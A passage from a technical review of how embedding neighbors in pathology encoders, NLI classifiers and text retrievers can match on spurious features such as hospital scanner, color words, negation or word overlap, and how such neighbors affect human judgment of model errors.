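de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly remove the center's influence from what an encoder has learned. Centers treat different groups of patients, so removing that influence would probably remove some real medical differences too. Backgrounds and birds are correlated in a similar way in Waterbirds. This doubt also applies to a possible reply, that an encoder trained without labels should capture every difference between images and its users can remove the center's influence afterward.

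### How PathoROB changed the index

A neighbor that shares both the cancer type and the center adds one to the top of de Jong and colleagues' index and one to the bottom. If most neighbors are of this kind, the index will be close to 1, whichever feature the encoder matched on. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, addressed this in a benchmark called PathoROB, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. PathoROB's index leaves out neighbors that match on both features or on neither:

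$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{\sum_i L_i}{\sum_i (L_i+C_i)}$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of neighbors of patch $i$ that share only its biological label, and $C_i$ is the number that share only its center. The index ranges from 0, if all these neighbors share the center, to 1, if all share the biological label. It also leaves out neighbors from the query's own slide.

The two versions can rank encoders differently, as this invented example with ten neighbors shows. Encoder A has the same neighbors as in the earlier example.

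| What the neighbors share with the query | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer type and center | 4 | 9 |
| Cancer type only | 2 | 0 |
| Center only | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Original index | 6/7 = 0.86 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| PathoROB index | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0/1 = 0 |

Encoder B scores higher on the original index, and nearly all of its neighbors have the correct label. But none of them is an example of the same cancer from another center. PathoROB's index reveals the resulting risk that a vote among them would fail if the memory contained no examples of that cancer from the query's own center.

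The benchmark has four datasets with about 100,000 patches, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 encoders and found that the center influenced all of them. BIFOLD's announcement of the journal article reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that encoders trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. According to BIFOLD, encoders trained on images together with text reports were among the best. On ordinary photographs, by contrast, image-text models responded most to the camera.

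Average scores hide large differences between datasets. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) remeasured PathoROB's index for ten encoders, before and after further training. The table gives the index for five of them before that training. The TCGA patches come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, Camelyon contains lymph nodes with and without breast cancer, and Tolkach ESCA contains tissue from the esophagus.

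| Encoder | TCGA | Camelyon | Tolkach ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.858 | 0.478 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.886 |

Among the Phikon-v2 neighbors that matched on just one feature, about 2% matched on the biology in Camelyon, compared with about 77% in the esophagus tissue. An encoder's score on one kind of tissue therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on another, although Phikon-v2 is the weakest of the five encoders on all three datasets.

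Filiot and colleagues also give some evidence about which difference between hospitals matters. They examined Camelyon patches from five Dutch medical centers, three of which used the same scanner model while the other two each used a different one. On a two-dimensional map of Phikon-v2's embeddings, patches from the three centers with the same scanner merged into one cloud, and those from the other two formed separate clusters. If staining or patients were the main cause of the clustering, the three centers would have no obvious reason to merge. The scanner is therefore the most likely cause, though each of the other two scanners appears at only one center, so its effect can't be separated from that of other differences there.

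They then clustered the full embeddings without labels and compared the clusters with the centers and with the diagnosis. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match. It was 0.46 for the center and 0.00 for whether the patch contained cancer.

BIFOLD describes an error that this kind of embedding can cause. A model labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal, with high confidence, because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. The error came from a trained model rather than a plain neighbor vote, but a vote could easily make the same mistake if most of the stored patches from that hospital were normal.

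### Patches that the index does not count

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) argues that PathoROB's index makes it hard to compare encoders fairly, because a patch adds nothing to either count if none of its neighbors matches it on exactly one feature. On Camelyon, this excluded more than half of the patches for all 20 pathology encoders tested. The share that counted ranged from 9.6% for UNI to 46.3% for CONCHv1.5, so these two encoders' scores are based on quite different sets of patches.

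The reason is the choice of k. For each encoder, PathoROB finds the number of neighbors whose vote predicts the biological label most accurately, then uses the median of those numbers as k for all encoders. On Camelyon, the median was 11. But the Camelyon set contains 5,100 patches for each combination of diagnosis and center, so thousands of patches match a query on both. The first neighbor to match on only one feature typically ranked about 149th. On the other two datasets, the same procedure gave k values of 61 and 71, and most or nearly all patches counted.

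Grisi and colleagues also object that the index ignores distance. When they gave closer neighbors more weight, the scores on Camelyon changed by at most 0.07 and the ranking of encoders hardly changed, so the objection turned out to be minor in practice.

Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), does not fix the number of neighbors in advance. For each patch, the program goes down the ranking until it has found the five closest patches that share only the biological label and the five closest that share only the center. The margin is

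$$M=\frac{d_{\text{center}}-d_{\text{label}}}{d_{\text{center}}+d_{\text{label}}}$$

where $d_{\text{label}}$ is the average cosine distance to the five that share only the label, and $d_{\text{center}}$ is the average for the five that share only the center. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A positive margin means that the same kind of tissue from another center is closer than different tissue from the same center. Every patch gets a margin, so all encoders can be compared on the same patches.

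The table shows results on Camelyon for seven pathology encoders and for DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Vote accuracy measures how well the vote distinguishes tumor from normal tissue.

| Encoder | Vote accuracy | PathoROB index | Patches counted in the index | Median margin | Patches with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
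| CONCH | 97.1% | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 0.842 | 38.3% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 | 91.9% | 0.561 | 68.0% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

The accuracy column shows that a neighbor vote can be accurate even when the encoder is highly sensitive to the center. With Hibou-L, the vote is right 97.1% of the time. But for 99.3% of patches, the closest different tissue from the same center is nearer than the closest similar tissue from the other center, typically at about two-fifths of the distance. The vote works because the memory contains plenty of tumor and normal tissue from each center, so most queries have neighbors that match on both tissue and center.

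A real memory may be less balanced. If one hospital had supplied only normal tissue, a tumor from that hospital would have no neighbors that matched it on both tissue type and hospital. With Hibou-L or Phikon-v2, its closest neighbors would probably be normal tissue from the same hospital, and the vote would then label the tumor normal with high agreement. This should happen much less often with Virchow2, but every encoder had some patches whose margin was not positive, including about one in eight for Virchow2.

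DINOv2 did not train on tissue, yet its median margin is higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Training on medical images evidently does not guarantee that an encoder will give less weight to the center, and may sometimes make it give more. DINOv2 was also the least accurate of all the encoders at telling tumor from normal tissue, so low sensitivity to the center is not enough to make an encoder useful.

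Margins were better on the other two datasets, where the encoders' medians ranged from −0.01 to 0.40 on patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and from 0.11 to 0.58 on esophagus tissue, compared with −0.44 to 0.20 on Camelyon. But on both of these datasets, the worst tenth of patches still had a negative average margin for every encoder. Midnight-12k ranked first on both but seventh on Camelyon. It was trained entirely on TCGA, which may explain its lead on the TCGA patches, but other encoders trained on the same collection did not benefit in the same way.

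For ranking encoders, the new measure adds little. On Camelyon, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from PathoROB's index. Both also closely followed a simpler measure, how accurately a neighbor vote identifies the center. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge this and see the new measure's main advantage as giving each patch its own margin. A laboratory could use those margins to check whether the vulnerable patches come mostly from one disease, center or group of patients, though the researchers have not yet tried this.

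They tested whether the margin predicts errors in trained classifiers by fitting linear classifiers to training sets in which the center was increasingly correlated with the diagnosis. On Camelyon, encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on patches from centers in the training set and 0.64 on patches from other centers. PathoROB's index predicted the losses on centers in the training set about equally well. The encoder's sensitivity to the center therefore matters even when a linear layer replaces the neighbor vote.

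Some newer encoders produce one embedding for a whole slide, which might average out the peculiarities of single patches. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centers, and only PRISM had a positive median margin. When they used 3,000 biopsies and six grades of disease instead of benign and cancerous, the median was negative for all four. Finer grades may be harder to tell apart than the centers, but the two sets of biopsies also differed in other ways that may have contributed.

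Both the index and the margin require someone to have recorded the center, so neither can reveal an artifact that nobody has labeled. The center also combines the scanner, the stain, the tissue preparation and the patients. A low score shows that something about the center affects the neighbors, but identifying the cause requires a comparison like the one between scanners.

### Neighbors from the same slide

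PathoROB's index and CRoMa both exclude neighbors from the query's own slide, and there can be many of them. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient. All nine came from the same institution, so differences between centers could not have affected the results. Between 55% and 64% of each patch's 50 nearest neighbors came from the same slide, depending on the encoder, compared with the 11.1% expected by chance.

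These neighbors make a vote look much more accurate than it would be for a new patient. The task was to tell benign tissue from three Gleason patterns, which pathologists use to judge how aggressive a prostate cancer is. When the memory held other patches from the query's slide, a vote among five neighbors was right 72% to 80% of the time. When it held only patches from the other eight slides, accuracy fell to 47% to 60%. Always answering "pattern 4", the most common class, would have averaged about 46% over the nine slides, so some encoders did barely better than that.

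Some of the matching within a slide comes from biology rather than capture artifacts, since each patient's tissue is distinctive and one tumor may look much the same throughout a biopsy. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, had the embeddings that made the slide easiest to identify, but it also had the best accuracy on new slides, at 59.7%. With only nine slides, small differences between encoders mean little. Accuracy fell by a large amount for all seven, however, and a hospital that uses such a system on a new patient will not have labeled patches from that patient's slide in the memory.

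## Text neighbors that match on words instead of meaning

The features that mislead a text classifier are often easier to see than a scanner's traces, because they are ordinary words. Two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean different things, or mean the same thing in different words. If an encoder responds mainly to the words, a query's neighbors will have similar wording but lack the labeled property.

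Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels for how they relate. For the premise "A woman is playing a guitar on a stage," the hypothesis "A woman is making music" is labeled "entailment" because it follows from the premise. "The woman is asleep" is a "contradiction" because it conflicts with the premise, and "The woman is famous" is "neutral" because it might be true or false. The labeled concept is this logical relation, which no single word determines.

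Some words are nevertheless associated with particular labels. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues found such cues in SNLI, a widely used NLI dataset whose hypotheses were written by crowdworkers. As Wallace and colleagues recount, contradictions often contained negation words, or words such as "sleeping" that conflict with most activities, while entailments often used general words such as "outside". A program given only the hypothesis could therefore do much better than one that always gave the most common label.

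A second cue is word overlap. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed that NLI models tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, to catch models that do this. For example, the hypothesis "The banker is tall" shares all its words with the premise "The banker is in a tall building" but doesn't follow from it.

### Shirts and contradictions

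Rajani and colleagues looked for such cues in the neighbors themselves. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 1,666 SNLI pairs and took each pair's embedding from the last layer. They rescaled each embedding dimension to the same variance and searched for neighbors by Euclidean distance. This is weaker than whitening because correlated dimensions can still combine into one dominant direction.

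In one pair, the premise describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but BERT labeled the pair a contradiction. The left column of the table shows the four nearest training pairs, shortened, with the premise before the arrow and the hypothesis after it. The right column shows the four nearest pairs after Rajani and colleagues retrained BERT on a larger set.

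| Trained on the original 1,666 pairs | Trained on 8,330 pairs, including edited copies |
|---|---|
| A boxer in purple tries to block a punch → both boxers wear black pants | A man and a woman stand by a red statue → they are not sitting |
| A woman in a purple dress and black boots drinks from a glass bottle → the bottle is plastic | Three guys sit on rocks → they are not standing |
| A woman in purple and brown has a black dog beside her and a dog behind her → she is walking three dogs | Two boys play ball → they are not dancing |
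| A young lady in purple and black runs past an orange cone → she is walking calmly | A girl blows at a dandelion → she isn't swimming |
| All four are contradictions | All four are entailments |

Every pair on the left mentions colors, so Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had linked color words with contradiction. They checked this with LIME, a method that alters the input many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. The color words had large weights, so they probably influenced BERT's prediction.

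The evidence that colors determined the neighbors is weaker, because LIME tests the prediction, not the neighbor search. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which often mention clothing. Rajani and colleagues don't report how many contradictions mention a color, so four in a row may be less surprising than it looks. A more direct test would be to delete the colors from the query and see whether the search still returns the boxers and the dogs.

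BERT's own output layer also made most of the predictions. The neighbors voted only when that layer's confidence fell below a threshold, so for most queries they are at best evidence about the output layer's decision.

The deletion test described earlier supports only a general link between neighbors and predictions. Deleting the most frequently retrieved tenth of the training pairs lowered BERT's performance more than random deletion did. When Rajani and colleagues deleted 30%, performance fell by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random deletion. This does not show that the four pairs on the left caused the error about the shirts. A pair might be retrieved often because it is a typical example of its label.

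Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, ran a more specific version of this test. For each of 50 test examples, they deleted the 500 nearest training examples, retrained BERT, and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer. On MNLI, another NLI dataset, the probability fell by an average of 0.27 when they chose neighbors by Euclidean distance and 0.31 when they used cosine similarity, compared with 0.03 for random deletion. A query's neighbors therefore help produce its prediction, but the test can't distinguish neighbors that helped through their logic from those that helped through a shared cue.

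### Edited examples that strengthened "not"

Other researchers had created the larger training set by asking crowdworkers to edit each original pair just enough to change its label. These edits should weaken cues such as color, because a pair about purple shorts can now appear with more than one label. After retraining, BERT labeled the shirt pair correctly, and LIME no longer gave the colors much weight.

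However, all four new neighbors also have a negated hypothesis, like the query. They may have come up because of the word "not", or because they involve the same kind of reasoning, in which the premise describes what someone is doing and the hypothesis negates something incompatible with it. The vote is correct either way, so we can't tell from the label which explanation is right. The improvement may also be partly due to the new set being five times as large.

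Another pair shows that negation had become a misleading cue. In its hypothesis, one man is dressed up for a night out "while the other is not", and the correct label is neutral. BERT got this right when trained on the original pairs, and none of the four nearest hypotheses contained "not". After training on the larger set, BERT labeled the pair a contradiction. All four nearest hypotheses now contained "not", and three of the four pairs were labeled contradiction. The fourth was labeled entailment, apparently by mistake, because its hypothesis contradicted its premise. LIME gave "not" the largest weight.

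The likely cause is that inserting "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Rajani and colleagues report that "not" occurred about 37% of the time in the original training set and 60% in the larger one, though they don't say what these are percentages of. BERT's accuracy on entailments that contain a negation fell by 10%. Adding counterexamples to one cue therefore strengthened another, and overall accuracy would not have shown which pairs the model had become worse at classifying.

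### Word overlap among the neighbors

Two hand-picked queries cannot show how common such matches are. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and collected the HANS pairs that it wrongly labeled as entailments. In the nearest training pair, the average word overlap between premise and hypothesis was 0.56, compared with 0.40 in random pairs. Sentence-BERT, a sentence-comparison encoder that they had not trained on this task, retrieved pairs with an overlap of 0.39. BERT's neighbors therefore seem to share high word overlap because BERT was trained on the labels.

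Another possible explanation is that the search returned mostly entailments. Entailments tend to have more overlap than other pairs, so this would raise the average even if the encoder ignored overlap. Comparing the retrieved pairs with random entailments, instead of random pairs of every kind, would help to decide between the two explanations.

HANS may also exaggerate the problem. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) estimates how much each training example affected a prediction, rather than how similar the examples are. For HANS pairs, the most influential examples tended to have high word overlap. For 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, the link between influence and word overlap was considerably weaker.

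A neighbor vote does little to correct the error when an encoder relies on word overlap. Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on another NLI dataset, then tested it on HANS pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. It labeled 23.3% correctly, and 25.4% when a neighbor vote replaced its least confident answers. Guessing between the two labels would get about half right. Switching to RoBERTa, a similar model trained more thoroughly, raised accuracy far more than the vote did, to 78.7% without the vote and 79.4% with it.

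### Using neighbor agreement to find the cue

A retrieved text does not show which of its words made it similar, so a reader has to notice the color words unaided. Wallace and colleagues use the neighbors to score individual words instead. They remove one word from the query, search again, and see how far agreement among the neighbors falls:

$$g(w_i)=c(x)-c(x_{-i})$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $c$ is the share of neighbors, over all layers, that support the original prediction. If removing the word "sleeping" lowers that share from 90% to 40%, the word's importance is 0.5.

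On SNLI, they ranked the words of each hypothesis by this score and looked up the cues that Gururangan and colleagues had found. In contradictions, "nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared, and "sleeping" had an average rank of 1.64. In neutral pairs, "tall" averaged 1.09. Most of the cues ranked lower when they scored words by the drop in the network's confidence instead. For example, "no" averaged 5.74 by confidence and 2.53 by neighbor agreement.

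A word can rank high even when the model did not rely on a shortcut. "Nobody" changes the meaning of a sentence, so a model that understood the sentence perfectly would respond to it too. The model's errors are more informative, such as one where the premise describes a man in a blue shirt and the hypothesis is that a man is wearing a black shirt. The model labeled this an entailment, and the importance score was high for "wearing" but not for the color that makes the hypothesis false.

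Wallace and colleagues also looked at the retrieved examples and found none that people could interpret, on SNLI or on movie reviews. By contrast, Rajani and colleagues found clear cues in colors and negations. The two teams used different encoders, and Rajani and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a pattern, so it is unclear how often cues in text neighbors are this easy to see.

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues looked for words that many neighbors share. They used movie reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as "6/10". In one variant, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the training reviews nearest to a test review from those farthest away, using only the words in them. For 99 of 100 test reviews, a number from 1 to 10 was among the five words most useful to the classifier. Replacing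 the rating with its opposite, such as 9 in place of 1, also changed the predicted label for 34% of the reviews. A rating is good evidence of what a reviewer thought, so it is spurious only if the task is to judge the prose.

Training on labels can also change which words a word's embedding is close to. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative. Before training, the nearest words to "movie" in RoBERTa included "film" and "music". Afterward they included "flawed" and "disappointing". These are neighbors of words, not reviews, but they suggest how the word "movie" could pull a favorable review toward negative ones.

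### Encoders trained to compare sentences

All these classifiers were trained on the labels they predicted. Many newer systems use a general-purpose text encoder without further training, so the neighbors depend on the kinds of similarity the encoder learned earlier.

Shared wording still has a strong effect on these encoders. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested them with sets of three sentences. In one set, the first sentence describes a child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake. The second describes the same scene with the two actions in reverse order. The third reuses the words of the first but swaps the objects, so the child is holding the cupcake. An encoder passes only if the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. Two large encoders from 2025, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and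 KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were nearly perfect when the third sentence named a different person or place. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as "open" to "closed" or "inside" to "outside".

*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested how well encoders distinguish meaning when word overlap can't help. Each pair of sentences used nearly the same words, and the amount of overlap was matched between paraphrases and pairs with different meanings. The score is the chance that a random paraphrase pair has a higher similarity than a random pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5. Typical encoders scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best of 19 scored 0.70.

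Deng then built a memory of 2,222 sentences and searched it with paraphrases. For some queries, the memory also held a sentence with nearly the same words as the correct answer but a different meaning. The nearest stored sentence was correct for only 46.8% of these queries. The overall rate was 71.4%, which implies roughly 80% for the other queries. On ordinary questions from the website Quora, where rewordings usually share words with the original, the rate was 86.2%. Wording is therefore a useful guide in everyday text, and the encoder fails mainly when the memory contains a sentence with similar words but a different meaning.

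The difficulty seems to come largely from embedding each sentence separately. When Llama 3, Mistral and the larger Qwen2.5 language models read both sentences together, a linear classifier on their internal state scored between 0.90 and 0.96. Some other models gained less, such as the older GPT-2 XL, which reached 0.76. Separate embeddings can improve with training on such pairs: three encoders that Deng trained this way reached 0.87 to 0.93 but got worse at comparing ordinary questions.

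Negation is a particular weakness of general-purpose text encoders, which often give "not" too little weight. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a news sentence with a paraphrase and with its own negation, and most of the encoders it covers did not rate the paraphrase much higher. Rajani and colleagues found the reverse error in BERT trained on NLI labels, which gave "not" too much weight. After switching from an NLI-trained model to a general-purpose encoder, a designer may get neighbors that differ from the input only by a "not", instead of neighbors that share only that word with it.

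*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares the internal activity of nine language models, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, and also finds that sharing a word form raises similarity more than sharing a meaning. But shared words are usually legitimate evidence when the label is the topic of a message. The risk of misleading matches is greatest for labels that depend on who did what, on a negation, or on a small detail.

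### Matches on language and source

Whole documents can also match because they come from the same source. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used summaries of Swiss court cases in German, French and Italian, and summaries of US Supreme Court cases from different publishers. Given one summary, the encoder had to find the summary of the same case in another language or from another publisher. They then removed the part of the embedding that predicts the language or publisher and searched again. The table shows how often the nearest document was the right one before and after the removal.

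| Encoder | German and French | French and Italian | LexisNexis and Wikipedia, both in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 17.8% → 74.8% | 82.1% → 97.9% | 18.8% → 34.1% |
| E5-large | 30.0% → 85.2% | 83.1% → 98.3% | 20.9% → 38.1% |
| Nomic-v2 | 59.6% → 76.7% | 96.8% → 97.9% | 25.4% → 38.4% |

The gains are strong evidence that language and source had been lowering the right document's rank. With E5-base, the embedding already contained the information needed to match most German and French summaries, but language had a larger effect on the distances. Fan and colleagues also found that removal helped more when a single direction accounted for more of the embeddings' variance (a correlation of 0.79), which fits the earlier point about variance and distance.

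They suggest that this happens partly because of how these encoders are trained. A training batch often comes from one source, so the encoder learns to tell that source's documents apart by content but is rarely trained to match documents from different sources. A memory that pools hospital letters and journal abstracts could then return documents of the same type as the query, whatever the disease. Source does not always matter this much. When Fan and colleagues tried to remove the publisher from English news articles from dozens of outlets, the search did not improve.

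### What changes in document search

Search engines use embeddings to find documents that answer a question, rather than examples with the same label. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders built for this kind of search. The researchers wrote questions about facts in Wikipedia articles, then varied one property of the documents at a time. The encoders gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did, repeated the name, stated the answer near the beginning, or were short.

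In the hardest test, eight search models scored two documents for each of 250 questions. One document named the subject of the question twice and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences on each side. The models ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, for example, a document that repeated the title and mentioned the game's mixed reviews ranked above one that named the publisher.

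The test deliberately combines several disadvantages, and a document mostly about something else is arguably a poor result even if it contains the answer. The low percentages therefore do not estimate how often ordinary searches fail. They also do not apply to a classifier that compares reviews with each other, or NLI pairs with each other. In such a classifier, the query and the stored examples are the same kind of text, so a preference for short documents might disappear or become a preference for texts of similar length. A preference for exact names is more likely to remain, for example when two complaints about different faults name the same product.

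## Why readers find spurious neighbors convincing

When a program labels a picture "kingfisher" and shows five kingfishers as its reason, they are weak evidence that it recognized the bird, because an encoder that responded only to riverbanks would usually have retrieved five kingfishers too. Most people would still conclude that the program recognized the bird.

### How little a matching label proves

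We can compare two imaginary encoders using the memory from the earlier worked example, which has 1,000 examples in each of two classes. In each class, 95% of the examples have that class's usual spurious feature. One encoder responds only to the labeled concept, so all its neighbors have the query's true label. The other responds only to the spurious feature, so it retrieves at random from the examples that share this feature with the query.

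A typical query shares its spurious feature with 950 examples of its own class and 50 of the other, so the second encoder retrieves a neighbor with the right label 95% of the time. To measure how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another, divide its probability under the first by its probability under the second. For one neighbor with the right label, this likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If five neighbors are independent, their ratios multiply:

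$$\left(\frac{1}{0.95}\right)^5\approx 1.29$$

The five neighbors are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the first encoder as under the second. If the two encoders were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 1.29/2.29, or about 56%.

A counterexample query shares its spurious feature with only 50 examples of its own class and 950 of the other. The neighbor returned by the second encoder then has the right label only 5% of the time, so a single correctly labeled neighbor favors the first encoder by 1/0.05, or 20 to 1, and raises its probability from 50% to 95%. Typical queries would need 59 correctly labeled neighbors to provide evidence this strong.

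However, most readers will see few counterexamples. If 5% of queries are counterexamples, someone who checks ten random queries has a 60% chance of seeing none.

Real neighbors may provide even less evidence than this. They are often not independent, so five patches from one slide may provide little more evidence than one patch. The spurious feature can also predict the label more than 95% of the time. In Waterbirds, 98.4% of the stored pictures with land backgrounds show landbirds, so retrieving five landbirds for another landbird on land favors the first encoder by less than 1.1 to 1.

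Many programs also show only neighbors that have the predicted label. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, for example, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people the three closest training pictures from the predicted class. The labels in such a display are the same whether the encoder matched on the labeled concept or on a spurious feature (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1), so only the pictures' appearance can help readers tell which it was.

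### What readers can and cannot see

A spurious match can look right because it often shows the named object. If the query and its neighbor both show a kingfisher on a riverbank, a reader who compares them will find the same beak and colors. That comparison gives the reader no reason to ask whether the encoder used the beak or the riverbank.

There is some evidence that people cannot predict a network's similarity scores by looking at the images. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied two bird classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, that compare parts of a picture with small patches from training pictures. Participants rated how similar the matched parts looked. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

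Part-prototype classifiers match patches rather than whole images, so the result may not carry over to ordinary neighbors. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that people give very different answers when asked to score a vague idea such as similarity. Noisy ratings would lower the correlation even if people had a fair idea of what the network was matching.

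The label probably also draws attention to the object, so that someone who reads "kingfisher" under a picture looks at the bird before the riverbank. This is an inference, since no user study seems to have shown the same neighbors with and without their labels. The closest evidence comes from heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network. When Kim and colleagues added the true class names to a test with heatmaps, participants became slightly worse at picking out the correct prediction. The researchers suggest that the names made people favor heatmaps that covered the named object. But each version had only 50 participants, so the slight drop could be due to chance.

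Readers can't see many of the capture artifacts that cause images to match. Ramos and colleagues noted that people often can't see the changes in compression and sharpening that an encoder detects. A pathologist might see that two patches have the same stain, but probably not that they came from the same scanner. No one seems to have tested how people judge neighbors that match on such traces.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen made almost invisible changes to pictures so that a network mislabeled them, then asked people whether the network's label was right. Some participants saw only the picture, the label and the network's confidence, while others also saw three neighbors or a heatmap. For dog breeds, the neighbors and heatmaps tended to make people agree with the wrong label. The neighbors often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, and most participants could not tell the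 two apart.

For everyday ImageNet objects with the same kind of changes, people who saw neighbors judged 75.07% of the labels correctly, about 4 percentage points more than people who saw only the confidence. For example, when the network labeled an altered picture of a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbors had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Readers can therefore reject a wrong label even when they cannot see what caused the error, as long as the neighbors look clearly different from the query. They don't have this clue when a spurious match shows the right kind of object.

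### Errors look less wrong beside their neighbors

Participants in user studies usually judge whether a predicted label is right, not whether the encoder matched on the right feature. A participant who accepts a correct label therefore answers correctly even if the match supporting it is spurious. As a result, these studies mainly provide evidence about how neighbors affect people's ability to notice incorrect predictions.

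*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with handwritten digits. A neural network labeled each digit, and a separate neighbor search, weighted by the features the network had used, found similar training examples. Participants rated the network's answers with or without these neighbors. The neighbors made wrong answers seem less wrong but did not increase trust in the system. An earlier report on this work, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), describes the same effect on how people judged errors in two experiments with 349 people.

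Participants were not fully persuaded and still recognized the errors as errors, according to Ford and Keane's *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (2022). They had been reading and writing these digits since childhood, so they could easily check the network's answers.

Ford and Keane then tested what happens when people know less by showing 96 English speakers both familiar digits and digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant judged 21 answers in each script, nine of them wrong, and saw three neighbors with each answer. They saw a standard example of every digit before they started.

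| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people recognized as correct | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognized as errors | 77% | 43% |
| How correct the errors seemed, from 1 to 5 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| How helpful the neighbors seemed for errors, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed more than half of the errors on Kannada digits, yet rated the neighbors for those errors as fairly helpful. Someone who doesn't know the script would miss many errors anyway, and nobody judged the digits without neighbors, so the study can't show how much the neighbors contributed.

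In a later experiment, Ford and Keane (2025, *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*) compared two ways of choosing the examples. They showed Kannada digits to 98 people with no knowledge of the script. One group saw the three nearest neighbors from the predicted class. The other saw three examples typical of that class, which the program chose by comparing training pictures with the class's median image. Half of the 36 answers were wrong.

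People who saw the nearest neighbors rated wrong answers 2.83 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 2.49 for people who saw typical examples. They also judged fewer answers correctly (65% against 70%) and took longer per answer (15.7 seconds against 12.9). The two groups rated correct answers almost identically.

Spurious neighbors probably convince readers because a search for the nearest examples of a wrong class finds the members of that class that look most like the query. In this experiment, these neighbors were closer to the query than the typical examples were, but farther from the median image of their class. For instance, if a badly written 4 resembles a 9, the search will return badly written 9s that resemble the 4. A reader sees a good match and may not realize that most 9s look different.

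The typical examples helped people catch errors, but they explain what the network did less well. The ranking formula measures a training image's distance from the median image, not from the query. If the network had labeled a digit based on a scanning artifact, three well-written examples of the predicted digit would probably not reveal it.

The two groups' trust in the system did not differ significantly, so asking people how much they trust a system may not reveal that its neighbors make errors harder to spot.

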